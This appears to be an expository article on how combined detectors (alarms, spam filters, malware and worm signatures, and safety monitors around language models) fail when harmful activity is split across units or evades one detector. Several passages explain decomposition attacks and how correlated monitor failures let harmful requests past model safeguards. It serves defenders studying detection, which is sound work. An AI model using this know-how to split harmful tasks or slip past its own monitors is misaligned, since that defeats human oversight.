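# How splitting harmful content evades detectors that require several signals at once

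## Detectors and the rules that combine them

Many burglar alarms combine two motion sensors, one that detects body heat and one that sends out microwaves and detects changes in their reflections. The alarm sounds only when both sensors respond together. Sunlight can set off the heat sensor and a swaying branch can set off the microwave sensor, but few harmless things set off both, so the household has fewer false alarms. However, an intruder can avoid triggering the alarm by evading just one of the sensors.

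Spam filters, network intrusion detection systems and the safeguards around AI language models often check a message, a stream of network traffic or a conversation for several signs of harm, and act only when enough of them appear together. Harmful activity split into pieces can then go undetected, because each piece carries too few of the signs or because the signs never appear in the same place. How easily this happens depends on what the system combines and over what stretch of data.

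A *detector* is a component that takes in data and returns a label or score for one kind of sign. Examples include the heat sensor, a program that scores an e-mail for words common in fraud, and a language model that grades how dangerous a request looks. A *trigger* is the condition under which the detectors' outputs lead to an alarm, a refusal or human review. Every trigger has a *unit of observation*, which is the body of data it applies to together, such as one message, conversation, network address or account. It also has a *window*, the stretch of time or text over which the system collects signs before it checks the condition. For the burglar alarm, the unit is a room and the window is a moment.

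Two numbers describe how well a detector or a trigger works. *Recall*, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful cases that it flags. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The *base rate* is a property of the traffic, the share of all cases that are harmful. In most security work, the base rate is tiny.

### Three rules and their arithmetic

An *any-detector rule* fires when at least one detector flags (logical OR). A *conjunctive rule* fires only when every required detector flags (logical AND). A *threshold rule* fires when at least k of n detectors flag, or when a count or summed score passes a limit. The k-of-n form is the same as the any-detector rule when k = 1 and the conjunctive rule when k = n.

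Correlation rules and cascades also combine signals. A *correlation rule* raises an alarm when related events occur together, in sequence, or in sufficient number within a time window. A *cascade* runs detectors one after another, and each later detector examines only what an earlier one flagged. A cascade raises an alarm only if every stage flags the content, so it has the same recall as a conjunctive rule over the same detectors, but its slow, resource-intensive stage handles only a small part of the traffic.

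Suppose the detectors err independently: among harmful cases, a flag from one detector is no guide to whether another will flag, and the same holds among harmless cases. Write r₁, r₂, …, rₙ for their recalls. The any-detector rule misses a harmful case only if every detector misses it, so its recall is

1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − rₙ).

The conjunctive rule needs a flag from every detector, so its recall is the plain product

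r₁ · r₂ · … · rₙ.

For a k-of-n rule whose detectors all have the same recall r, add up the chances of exactly k flags, exactly k + 1, and so on up to n:

Σ (j from k to n) C(n, j) · r^j · (1 − r)^(n − j),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j detectors out of n. Put false-positive rates in place of recalls, and the same three formulas give the false-positive rate of the trigger.

Suppose three independent detectors each have a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. If any one detector is enough to flag a request, recall is 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999 and the false-positive rate is 1 − 0.95³, about 0.143. If two of the three must flag it, recall is 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 0.972 and the false-positive rate is 0.00725. If all three must flag it, recall drops to 0.9³ = 0.729 and the false-positive rate to 0.05³ = 0.000125. Suppose also that the detectors screen a million requests,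 of which 100 are harmful.

| Rule | Recall | False-positive rate | Harmful requests flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 0.9 | 0.05 | 90 | about 50,000 | 1 in 557 |
| Any of three | 0.999 | 0.143 | 100 | about 142,600 | 1 in 1,430 |
| Two of three | 0.972 | 0.00725 | 97 | about 7,250 | 1 in 76 |
| All three | 0.729 | 0.000125 | 73 | about 125 | 1 in 2.7 |

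If a reviewer needs five minutes per alarm, the any-detector rule creates nearly 12,000 hours of work, the two-of-three rule about 610 hours, and the all-three rule less than 17. The all-three rule lets 27 of the 100 harmful requests through, but a defender with one reviewer may still choose it because that reviewer would never get to most of the alarms from the other rules.

A defender can also keep the any-detector rule and make each detector stricter. To hold the combined false-positive rate at α with n detectors, each detector must run at a false-positive rate of 1 − (1 − α)^(1/n), which is known as the Šidák correction. For three detectors and a combined rate of 1%, that is about 0.33% each. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, uses this correction in a system that monitors safety classifiers for drift, but warns that it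 assumes independent statistics. The slightly stricter rate α/n keeps the combined rate at or below α under any dependence. Both corrections lower recall, because a stricter detector misses more.

### Why false alarms decide the matter

Axelsson worked this through for computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). In his example, a site with a few dozen machines writes a million audit records a day and has two attempted intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. If every ten records count as one event, the site has 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. If a detection system catches every intrusion and has a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms are real. If the false-positive rate is one in 1,000, the site gets about 100 false alarms a day along with the two real ones, so only about 2% of alarms are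 real.

Recall affects the share of alarms that are real much less than the false-positive rate does. At the stricter setting, lowering recall from 1.0 to 0.7 reduces that share only from 66% to 58%. Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detection system is limited by its ability to suppress false alarms, not by its ability to recognise intrusions. Axelsson also compared published test results with the requirement, and several systems had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high.

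Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships. These suggested that most people no longer trust a device by the time half its alarms are false. By that standard, even the all-three rule in the table gives too many false alarms, with 125 false to 73 real.

### Weighing patterns instead of counting votes

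Counting votes discards information about which detectors raised a flag. If one detector is excellent and two are mediocre, a flag from the excellent one alone may be stronger evidence than flags from both of the others. In *Principled reasoning and practical applications of alert fusion in intrusion detection systems*, Gu, Cárdenas and Lee (2008) proposed ranking whole patterns of flags by a likelihood ratio.

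With n detectors there are 2ⁿ possible patterns of detector outputs, so three detectors have eight. A pattern's likelihood ratio is the probability that a harmful case produces it divided by the probability that a harmless case does. The best rule ranks the patterns from the highest ratio to the lowest, and the trigger fires on as many patterns from the top as the false-positive limit allows. If adding the next pattern would exceed the limit, the trigger fires on that pattern only some of the time, at random. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem from classical statistics, guarantees that no other rule over the same outputs has higher recall at the same false-positive rate. The ranking also removes the need to search through every rule. Three detectors allow 256 different rules, since each of the eight patterns may or may not raise an alarm, but at most nine of them can lie on the best trade-off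 curve between recall and false-positive rate.

For the three equal, independent detectors above, the ratio ranks requests by their number of flags. Each flag multiplies the ratio by 0.9/0.05 = 18, and each detector that doesn't flag the request multiplies it by 0.1/0.95, about 0.105. Three flags give 5,832, two flags about 34, one flag about 0.2 and none about 0.001. The best rules are therefore exactly all-three, two-of-three and any-of-three, and the defender only has to choose the one that suits the budget. At a base rate of one in 10,000, a request with exactly two flags has a 0.3% chance of being harmful, and a request with three flags has a 37% chance.

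Barreno, Cárdenas and Tygar proved a general version of this in *Optimal ROC Curve for a Combination of Classifiers* (2007). They showed that when detectors are independent and each is better than chance, the conjunctive and any-detector rules are always among the best available. This guarantee doesn't hold without independence. In one invented pair of detectors from the paper, the conjunctive rule has recall 0.325 at a false-positive rate of 0.1, while a rule that triggers when detector 1 flags and detector 2 does not has recall 0.375 at the same rate. In a second invented pair, the absence of a flag from both detectors is stronger evidence of harm than a flag from only one, which no system of positive weights on votes can express.

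Real detectors show a milder form of the effect. Gu and colleagues recorded half an hour of web traffic at Georgia Tech, about five million packets, and injected web attacks into the half they kept for testing. Three intrusion detectors analyzed the traffic: Snort, which matches known attack signatures, and PAYL and NetAD, which both look for unusual byte frequencies. An alarm from PAYL alone deserved priority over a joint alarm from Snort and NetAD, but a two-of-three vote accepts the joint alarm and rejects the one from PAYL. Across several data sets, the likelihood-ratio method outperformed AND, OR, majority voting and weighted voting.

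To use this method, the defender needs to know how often each pattern of detector results occurs among harmful cases and among harmless ones. The defender can calculate this by multiplying the detectors' individual rates only if the detectors are independent. Otherwise, somebody has to run all the detectors on labelled examples and count the patterns. Twenty detectors have more than a million possible patterns, and rare ones may appear once or never. The counts also describe only the attacks in the sample. The Georgia Tech attacks came from ready-made tools, so the ratios are right for attackers who behave like those tools.

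### When detectors err together

The table's figures assume that the three detectors are independent. If we know only that each has recall 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, the false-positive rate of the all-three rule can lie anywhere from 0 to 0.05, depending on how much the detectors' false positives overlap. In the worst case, the second and third detectors remove none of the first one's false alarms, and the 125 false alarms become 50,000. The rule's recall can lie anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9. Under the any-detector rule, the false-positive rate lies between 0.05 and 0.15, and recall between 0.9 and 1.

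A conjunctive rule is useful when the detectors raise different false alarms, and an any-detector rule is useful when they miss different harmful content. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) states the principle in nearly these terms after combining two monitors of a language model, one that reads the model's internal features and one handwritten parser. Its experiment is weak support because the conjunction did no better than the parser alone. The conjunction had perfect recall and no false positives, but the parser had no false positives either, and its recall must also have been perfect, since a conjunction can never have higher recall than either of its parts.

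Engineers who build safety systems learned long ago not to assume that redundant components fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, discuss experiments in which separately written programs failed together far more often than independence predicts. If two programs each failed once in a thousand demands, independent failures would coincide only once in a million. Joint failures are more common than that because separate teams make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem and the programs receive the same inputs. The pairs were still a good deal more reliable on average than single programs. Littlewood and Strigini also point out that joint failures can be rarer than independence predicts if each layer of a defence is especially strong against whatever is most likely to get through the others.

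The monitors that safeguard current language models seem to be some way from failing independently. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested four text classifiers and three monitors that read the protected model's internal activations. The test used 344 harmful requests that the model refused in blunt wording and answered in milder wording. Of the 21 possible pairs of monitors, 15 missed the same requests more often than independence predicts. With each monitor set to flag 1% of harmless requests, the best single monitor let 153 of the 344 through. The best pair, combined so that either monitor could flag a request, let 108 through but flagged 1.8% of harmless requests. The best single monitor let 116 through when loosened to the same 1.8%, so most of the pair's improvement came from flagging more requests. All seven monitors together, held to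 1% overall, let 184 through, which is 31 more than the best single monitor at that rate.

No attacker was adapting to the monitors in that test. The monitors shared a tendency to treat plain wording as a sign of harm. Sharing an information source has a similar effect. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) found that monitors reading the same record were fooled together. It also found that, at equal safety, a rule counting independent sources blocked fewer correct payments than a rule counting votes.

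### What an adversary changes

A recall of 0.9 is an average over the harmful cases in a test set, but adversaries do not draw their cases from that set. They can try different things and repeat what works. Littlewood and Strigini defend the use of probability here because the defender is still uncertain about what will arrive and when. They grant, however, that the process changes once someone finds a hole, because intruders may then exploit it intensively until somebody closes it. Misses that looked randomly scattered in testing then come in runs.

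The rule for combining detectors determines how much recall falls when an adversary can reliably avoid one of them. Suppose this happens with one of the three detectors, and the other two work as before. The any-detector rule still has recall 0.99. The two-of-three rule now needs both remaining detectors, so its recall falls from 0.972 to 0.81. The all-three rule falls from 0.729 to zero. In general, a k-of-n rule detects nothing once the adversary can reliably avoid n − k + 1 detectors, so avoiding one is enough to defeat a conjunctive rule, where k = n.

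Meanwhile the false-positive rate hardly moves, because harmless users have no reason to change what they do. The failure is therefore hard to notice for the people running the detector. The alarm queue is as short as it was on the day of the test and contains about as many false alarms. Only the real cases are missing, and these were already rare, at a base rate of one in 10,000.

An adversary can also evade likelihood-ratio fusion by shifting harmful activity towards a pattern that it ranks low. The Neyman–Pearson lemma guarantees an optimal ranking only for the pattern frequencies that the defender measured, and the shift makes the likelihood ratios based on those frequencies wrong.

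### Three ways through a combined trigger

The simplest gap in a conjunctive rule is that it misses harmful activity lacking one of the required signs. If the rule requires A, B and C, it misses activity that shows only A and B. An attacker may have removed C, or the rule's designer may have wrongly thought C was essential to the attack. For example, a computer worm signature may require every byte string on a list. If one of those strings was in all the samples but is not in every copy of the worm, the signature will miss some copies even though nobody tried to evade it.

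Harmful activity can also evade a rule that counts suspicious events by staying under the rule's limit. A rule that triggers at ten events an hour won't trigger at nine, however many hours the activity continues. All the signs are present and the detectors flag them correctly, but the rule doesn't trigger because its limit is set to tolerate the few suspicious events that harmless users produce.

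In the remaining case the signs are all present, and numerous enough, but they fall into different units of observation. Let a trigger look for A, B and C, and let the same three signs arrive in three different arrangements:

| Arrangement | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Any of three | Two of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together | A, B, C | – | – | fires | fires | fires |
| Partly divided | A, B | C | – | fires | fires | silent |
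| Fully divided | A | B | C | fires | silent | silent |

In the bottom row, each detector correctly flagged the sign it was built to flag. The system checked its condition three times and found only one of the three signs each time, so the condition was never met. Better detectors would not help. The any-detector rule fires, but it would flag too many harmless users to be practical if A, B and C are common among them, as they usually are when a designer requires all three.

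In a *decomposition attack*, someone deliberately divides a harmful task into parts that each look harmless. This can be harder to deal with than the table suggests, because a part may show no sign of harm until someone looks at it alongside the others.

Measured recall may not reflect any of this. Axelsson briefly mentioned the difficulty as the unit of analysis problem, which is how much data a system must examine before one can say that it has missed an intrusion. The article simply stipulated ten audit records. If testers label single requests, and A, B and C are each harmless on their own, then the bottom row of the table contains no harmful cases, and the trigger is scored as correct all three times it does not fire.

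The obvious repair is to enlarge the unit or the window so that it contains all the signs. A *stateful monitor* does this by keeping evidence from earlier requests and using it to judge later ones. But this also combines flags on harmless requests, which can cause more false alarms. Suppose the three detectors from before, each with a false-positive rate of 0.05, are used with the all-three rule on groups of ten requests, so that the flags may come from different requests within a group. If flags on harmless requests are independent, a given detector flags at least one request in a harmless group with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, about 0.40, and all three do with probability 0.40³, about 0.065. A million harmless requests make 100,000 groups and about 6,500 false alarms, compared with 125 when the same rule is applied to single requests. The defender then has to raise the limit, improve the detectors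 or hire reviewers. Even with the extra false alarms, a system that groups requests by account won't trigger the rule if A, B and C arrive under three different accounts.

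## Spam filters compared under three voting rules

Spam filtering is a good place to compare the rules on their own because every detector receives the whole message. No sign gets lost between units of observation, so differences in recall come from the detectors and the rule that combines them. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (Salman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) compares the any-detector rule, a majority vote and the conjunctive rule on text messages, using the same detectors for each.

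The researchers drew their messages from a collection of about 67,000 texts dating from 2012 to 2024. They set aside 5,000 spam and 5,000 harmless messages for testing and trained seven detectors of their own on the rest. The three strongest were BERT (a small language model), fastText (which works from fragments of words) and an LSTM (a neural network that processes text in order). They also tested seven public detectors from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

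They then altered a smaller set of spam messages in nine ways: extra spaces, inserted characters, deleted characters, swapped characters, similar-looking characters, substituted words, invisible characters, homoglyphs (letters from other alphabets that look the same) and reordered text. Reordered text didn't survive delivery to real phones, so it is left out here. The paper gives the set's size as 300 messages, but its percentages fit 392.

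The table shows the recall of BERT, fastText and the LSTM under each rule. The figures in brackets are predictions, calculated from each detector's own recall with the formulas for independent detectors.

| Spam messages | Any of three | Majority | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.7% (100.0%) | 99.2% (99.7%) | 90.8% (90.1%) |
| Inserted characters | 98.2% (99.8%) | 89.5% (91.6%) | 55.4% (51.7%) |
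| Extra spaces | 96.7% (99.3%) | 80.1% (85.1%) | 43.4% (35.7%) |
| Invisible characters | 96.2% (99.1%) | 76.8% (78.6%) | 27.6% (22.9%) |
| Homoglyphs | 83.4% (89.2%) | 45.4% (47.9%) | 18.4% (10.0%) |

The four remaining classes gave results close to those for inserted characters.

On unaltered spam, even the conjunctive rule caught nine messages in ten. The rules differed much more on altered spam. FastText alone caught only 33.4% of the homoglyph messages, so any conjunctive rule that includes fastText could catch at most that share.

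Adding detectors made the stricter rules worse. With all seven of the team's own detectors, recall on messages with extra spaces fell from 80.1% to 32.9% under the majority rule and from 43.4% to 3.8% under the conjunctive rule. Three of the four extra detectors were older classifiers that use word frequencies, and each caught fewer than one in five altered messages of any class. A majority of seven is four, so when those three classifiers miss a message, all four of the others have to flag it, and the majority rule works much like a conjunctive one.

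### Where the detectors miss the same messages

The independence formulas predict the results for unaltered spam to within a percentage point. For altered spam, the conjunctive rule consistently does better than the formulas predict, and the other two rules do worse.

Counting votes explains the pattern. For any three detectors, the recalls under the three rules add up to the sum of the detectors' own recalls, because both totals equal the average number of votes per spam message. On homoglyphs, both totals are about 147%, or roughly 1.5 votes per message. Shared errors can't change that total, but they can increase both the number of messages that get three votes and the number that get none. All three detectors missed 16.6% of the homoglyph messages, compared with the 10.8% expected if their errors were independent. With extra spaces, they all missed 3.3%, nearly five times the expected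 0.7%.

For two detectors there is an exact formula, which Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, apply to the safeguards around language models. If the detectors miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the harmful cases, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ √(m₁(1 − m₁) m₂(1 − m₂)).

If two detectors' misses are independent (ρ = 0), the chance that both miss a harmful case is the product of their miss rates, so two detectors that each miss 10% would both miss 1%. At a correlation of 0.3 they would both miss 3.7%, so a fairly modest correlation nearly quadruples the share of harmful cases that gets past a rule requiring only one detector to flag them.

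All seven public detectors missed the same 1.85% of the unaltered test spam, or more than 90 of 5,000 messages. Their individual recalls range from 68% to 91%, so if their errors had been independent, all seven would have missed only about five messages in a million. Salman and colleagues sorted a sample of 200 missed messages by type, and more than half were promotions. Many of the promotions that got past individual detectors combined advertising with ordinary content. The team suspects that several of the public detectors were trained on old spam collections, which would give them the same weaknesses.

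### What the single vote costs

The any-detector rule had the highest recall on every class of message, but its drawback is false positives. It flagged 2.86% of harmless messages with the three strongest of the team's own detectors and 11.36% with all seven. The four extra detectors raised recall on homoglyph spam only from 83.4% to 85.0%.

The figure of 11.36% calls for some caution because the seven detectors' published false-positive rates add up to only 6.38%. An any-detector rule can't flag more harmless messages than its members flag in total, so either the detectors or their settings must have differed between the two measurements.

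The public detectors' figures pass this check. The any-detector rule flagged 0.82% of harmless messages with the top three detectors and 13.90% with all seven. Nearly all of the increase came from one detector, which flagged 13.02% of harmless messages by itself. Each of the other six flagged 0.64% or less. Removing that one detector would cut most of the false alarms, but it was also one of the two best public detectors on homoglyph spam.

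Suppose 50 of every 1,000 incoming texts are spam. At a false-positive rate of 13.90%, the filter would block about 132 harmless texts to stop 49 spam messages. At 2.86%, it would block about 27 harmless texts. For channels that carry bank alerts and login codes, the team therefore recommends a majority or conjunctive rule or, as a second choice, the any-detector rule with only three detectors. The team publishes no false-positive rates for the two stricter rules, but the detectors' own rates limit how high those rates can be. Any majority of the top three detectors must include BERT or fastText, which flag 0.30% and 0.34% of harmless messages, so a majority vote can't flag more than 0.64%. But it would let through more than half of the homoglyph spam.

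Retraining one detector worked better than any vote. After the team added altered messages of every class to BERT's training data, BERT alone caught at least 94.6% of each class, including 99.5% of the homoglyph messages, and flagged 0.82% of harmless messages. Voting is more useful when the alteration is new. BERT retrained on only two classes, inserted and invisible characters, caught 79.7% of homoglyph spam. Combining it with fastText and the LSTM under the any-detector rule raised that to 88.6%, with a false-positive rate of 2.94%.

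### Three malware detectors that work differently

Some of the same researchers had tried the three rules on malware two years earlier. *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (Salman, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) covers three detectors: MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes; EMBER-RF, a classifier that uses statistics computed from the file; and ssdeep, which compares fingerprints of the file's parts with those of known files. The researchers altered 606 malicious and 101 harmless programs to mislead one detector at a time, then ran all three detectors on the altered programs. Each cell below gives recall, then the false-positive rate.

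| Files | Any of three | Majority | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 100% / 39.6% | 94.4% / 1.0% | 54.1% / 0% |
| Aimed at MalConv | 98.7% / 95.0% | 76.4% / 63.4% | 23.8% / 6.9% |
| Aimed at EMBER-RF | 99.8% / 96.0% | 94.7% / 20.8% | 53.3% / 2.0% |
| Aimed at ssdeep | 99.5% / 46.5% | 54.3% / 42.6% | 48.2% / 1.0% |

The any-detector rule kept its recall above 98% throughout. Its false-positive rate was about 95% when the target was either of the two detectors other than ssdeep. The paper reports a rate of 46.5% when ssdeep was the target, but that can't be right. Another table in the paper shows that ssdeep alone flagged all 101 harmless files aimed at it, so an any-detector rule that includes ssdeep must flag them too. The recalls in the ssdeep row are also inconsistent. Those of the three voting rules add up to 202%, when they should match the 153% total of the three detectors'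 own recalls.

The majority rule's results did depend on which detector the files targeted. Files aimed at MalConv also affected EMBER-RF. Both detectors flagged more than 70% of the harmless files, and two of the three votes make a majority. Files aimed at EMBER-RF had little effect on the other two detectors, and the majority rule's false-positive rate on them was 20.8%.

These false-positive rates apply to an unusual situation, since malware authors have little reason to disguise other people's harmless programs as malware. The 39.6% rate on unaltered files is closer to what a user would face, and it comes almost entirely from EMBER-RF. The perfect recall on unaltered files is less impressive because ssdeep's database already contained the test files' fingerprints.

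Except in the ssdeep row, every figure in the table is within about one percentage point of the value from the independence formulas. So real detectors can err almost independently. These three probably do so because they use quite different representations of a file, whereas the spam detectors all use the message text.

### When one input fools several detectors

The any-detector rule may add little protection against an attacker who knows every detector. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) combined three detectors of manipulated images and flagged an image if any one of them did. An attacker had to change an image by 0.11 on the study's distance scale to fool an image classifier alone, and by 0.18 to fool the classifier and all three detectors. People still couldn't notice the larger change.

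The three detectors had overlapping weaknesses. Images made to evade either of two detectors also evaded the third in 96% and 92% of cases, so the third added very little to the others. Images made to evade the third evaded the other two in only 21% and 18% of cases. Two detectors can therefore look nearly redundant or fairly independent, depending on which one the test images were made to evade.

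Salman and colleagues tested every combination on one fixed set of altered messages and did not try to defeat the combined vote. Given the result above, their any-detector recall of 83.4% on homoglyphs is probably too optimistic against a sender who can keep testing messages on the whole filter.

Later studies have examined when detectors share weaknesses. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, trained 60 detectors of faked faces, altered images to fool each one, and tested those images on all the others. An image that targeted one detector fooled another 7% or 20% of the time on average, depending on how it was altered. The rate was higher when the two detectors shared a network design, earlier training or training data. *RAID* (2025) found a similar pattern among seven detectors of AI-generated images. Images altered to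 fool one detector mainly fooled others in the same family of network designs.

A detector can have a serious weakness even when attacks on it have a low average success rate. When Mamede and colleagues counted an image as a success if any of its altered versions fooled the target, the average success rate rose to 64%. That figure already excludes versions made with detectors that shared the target's exact network design or covered all the fakes in its training data.

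Different designs don't guarantee different errors, either. Alotaibi and Ahmed placed seven safeguards of several kinds around a language model and let any one of them block a request. Four of the seven blocked almost none of the requests that an adversary had optimised. Much of the remaining agreement between safeguards arose because some harmful requests were easier to get through than others, whatever the safeguard. The combination also performed worse than the safeguards' separate results predicted. With the strongest safeguard removed, 57% of attacks succeeded, against a predicted 47%. The combined system refused 82% of a set of harmless requests, against a predicted 56%.

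Researchers who use language models to grade text have measured this loss. If the errors of n graders have an average correlation of ρ, the graders carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine graders, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent graders. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten graders were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

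### Misses that no vote can repair

Voting can make up for misses that the detectors don't share, but no voting rule can catch an item that every detector misses. The malware collection *EMBER2024* (2025) includes 6,315 malicious files that none of about 70 antivirus products detected at first. The products use several kinds of technology, but even the any-detector rule would have missed them all. When the researchers scanned the files again at least 30 days later, enough products recognised them to confirm that they were malicious. Adding a new detector may not solve the problem. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports that the model released with EMBER2024 catches 94.48% of ordinary test malware at a false-positive rate of 1%, but does substantially worse on those files.

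Voting also can't combine signals from separate messages. Every detector in the spam study classified one text at a time, so none could connect a fraudster's friendly greeting on Monday with a request for money on Friday.

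## Worm signatures that require every token

A worm signature can require all of its detectors to match within a single message. Each detector is much simpler than a spam classifier, because it only checks whether a short string of bytes is present.

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer by exploiting flaws in server software. Intrusion detection systems look for worms by searching network traffic for known byte patterns, called signatures. In the early 2000s experts wrote signatures by hand, typically hours or days after a new worm appeared. Research systems such as Honeycomb, Autograph and EarlyBird automated this by finding one long string that recurred across suspicious traffic. But a *polymorphic* worm re-encodes itself each time it spreads, so its copies may have no long string in common.

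Newsome, Karp and Song, in *Polygraph* (2005), argued that such a worm can't change all of its bytes, as a virus stored in a file may, because it has to trigger a particular flaw in somebody else's program. They examined more than fifteen known flaws and found that nearly all of them require some fixed bytes in any successful attack. Some of these bytes are protocol keywords that lead the server to the faulty code, and others are part of a memory address that redirects the server once the flaw is triggered. These fixed strings are short, and each also occurs in harmless traffic. Polygraph, their signature generator, therefore combines several strings, since few harmless messages contain them all.

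### Three signature types

Polygraph's unit of observation is a flow, the data sent over one connection. A separate tool first sorts flows into a suspicious pool and an innocuous pool. It might count all traffic to a decoy machine as suspicious, because nobody has a legitimate reason to contact it. Polygraph then extracts *tokens*, which are strings of at least two bytes that recur in the suspicious pool.

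A conjunction signature matches a flow that contains all of its tokens, in any order. To learn one, Polygraph keeps every token that appears in all the suspicious samples.

A token-subsequence signature requires all of its tokens in a fixed order. Polygraph learns it by aligning two samples so that their shared bytes match, then aligning the result with each remaining sample in turn. An alignment gains one point for each matching byte and loses 0.8 for each gap, which favours unbroken strings over scattered letters. Scattered letters make poor signatures because they often appear by chance. The letters o, n, e and z, in that order with anything between them, have a 54.8% chance of appearing in 1,000 random bytes, compared with about 0.006% for the unbroken string "two".

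A Bayes signature assigns each token a score, the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in the suspicious pool to its frequency in the innocuous pool. The signature matches a flow if the scores of the tokens it contains add up to more than a threshold, which Polygraph sets as low as a chosen false-positive limit allows. This resembles the likelihood-ratio ranking of flag patterns described earlier, except that it assumes the tokens are independent and ignores the evidence from missing tokens.

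Suppose the suspicious pool holds three messages, with whole words as tokens:

- violet sparrow kettle onion harbour
- violet kettle pencil window harbour
- violet carpet kettle harbour lamp

All three contain "violet", "kettle" and "harbour", in that order. If "violet" appears in half of ordinary messages, "kettle" in a tenth and "harbour" in a hundredth, the words' scores are 0.3, 1.0 and 2.0, using logarithms to base 10. If the words occur independently and the false-positive limit is 0.2%, the lowest possible threshold is 2.3.

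| New message | Conjunction | Token subsequence | Bayes (score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| violet tulip kettle harbour | match | match | match (3.3) |
| harbour lemon kettle violet | match | no match | match (3.3) |
| kettle marble harbour | no match | no match | match (3.0) |
| harbour basket | no match | no match | no match (2.0) |
| violet ribbon kettle | no match | no match | no match (1.3) |

The conjunction signature would match one in 2,000 ordinary messages, and the Bayes signature would match one in 1,000. The token-subsequence signature would match one in 12,000 if the words were equally likely to appear in any order.

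### Results on three worms

No real polymorphic worms were available, so Newsome and colleagues made their own from three published attacks. Two of the attacks targeted the web servers Apache and ATPhttpd, and the third targeted BIND, which answers domain-name (DNS) queries. They randomized every byte that each attack didn't need, to imitate a perfectly disguised worm.

The innocuous pools held 45,111 web flows, recorded over five days at a research laboratory, and 500,000 DNS flows from a university's server. The team measured false positives on 125,301 web flows and a million DNS flows recorded later at the same two places. The table gives the results for the Apache and BIND worms, with approximate flow counts calculated from the published percentages.

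| Signature | False positives, Apache worm | False positives, BIND worm |
|---|---|---|
| Longest shared string | 92.5% (115,900 flows) | 0.3279% (3,279 flows) |
| Best single string | 0.008% (10 flows) | 0.0023% (23 flows) |
| Conjunction | 0.0024% (3 flows) | 0% |
| Token subsequence | 0.0008% (1 flow) | 0% |
| Bayes | 0.008% (10 flows) | 0.0023% (23 flows) |

Every signature in the table matched every test copy of its worm. The ranking on web traffic is based on counts of ten, three and one flows from a single site, which are weak evidence about the exact rates. The BIND conjunction has only two tokens, the longest string and the best string in the table. If they occurred independently in harmless traffic, they would appear together in about 0.08 flows per million, which is consistent with the observed zero.

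The Bayes signatures did no better than the best single string because in practice they were single-string rules. In the Apache signature, the address token scored 3.15 against a threshold of 1.99, and the other five tokens together scored 0.12. In the BIND signature, the two tokens scored 4.33 and 1.76 against a threshold of 4.22. A threshold just above 4.33 would have required both tokens, and one below 1.76 would have accepted either. The team had set the false-positive limit at 0.001%, but both signatures exceeded it on later traffic, the Apache one by a factor of eight.

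The team also tested suspicious pools that contained harmless flows. A single harmless flow would ruin a plain conjunction, because a token must appear in every sample to enter the signature. For the conjunction and token-subsequence types, Polygraph therefore groups similar flows first. It starts with each flow in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose joint signature has the fewest false positives, until any further merger would cause too many. It then publishes a signature for each group of at least three flows. With five worm flows and up to 50 harmless ones, these signatures still matched every copy of the worm.

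The Bayes signatures needed no grouping and worked until harmless flows made up more than 80% of the pool. Above that level they missed every copy of the worm, because Polygraph only scores tokens found in at least a fifth of the suspicious flows. Heavy noise also produced signatures for harmless traffic. At the highest noise levels, these added false positives of about 1% for the two exact types on web traffic and about 10% for Bayes. Generating a signature with grouping took up to ten minutes for 25 samples, while generating one without grouping took less than ten seconds for 100 samples.

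### Necessary and incidental signs

When Polygraph had only two worm samples, its signatures missed every later copy because they also required strings that the two samples shared by coincidence. With three or more samples, it learned the correct signature in every trial.

A *necessary* sign is one the attack can't work without, while an *incidental* sign just happens to appear with the attack in the samples. Polygraph only counts how often strings occur, so it can't distinguish between them.

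Suppose the three messages above all arrived on a Tuesday and also contained the word "Tuesday", which a tenth of ordinary messages contain. The conjunction now requires four words, and its false-positive rate falls to one in 20,000. But if Wednesday's copies say "Wednesday" instead, it matches none of them. Requiring a token that most copies keep also lowers recall. If a signature requires ten incidental tokens and each appears independently in 90% of later copies, its recall is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

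The Bayes signature still matches Wednesday's copies. "Tuesday" has a score of 1.0, and without it the copies score 3.3, above the threshold, which stays at 2.3. Newsome and colleagues expected this because a Bayes signature doesn't need all of its tokens to be present. When they tested it on worm copies that shared many strings by chance, it stayed accurate, while the other two types needed more samples than before.

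However, this works only if the necessary tokens can exceed the threshold on their own. If the false-positive limit in the example is tightened to 0.01%, the threshold rises to 3.3. Wednesday's copies no longer exceed it, so the Bayes signature now depends on "Tuesday" too. Dropping "Tuesday" wouldn't help, because "violet", "kettle" and "harbour" occur together in 0.05% of ordinary messages, which is above the limit.

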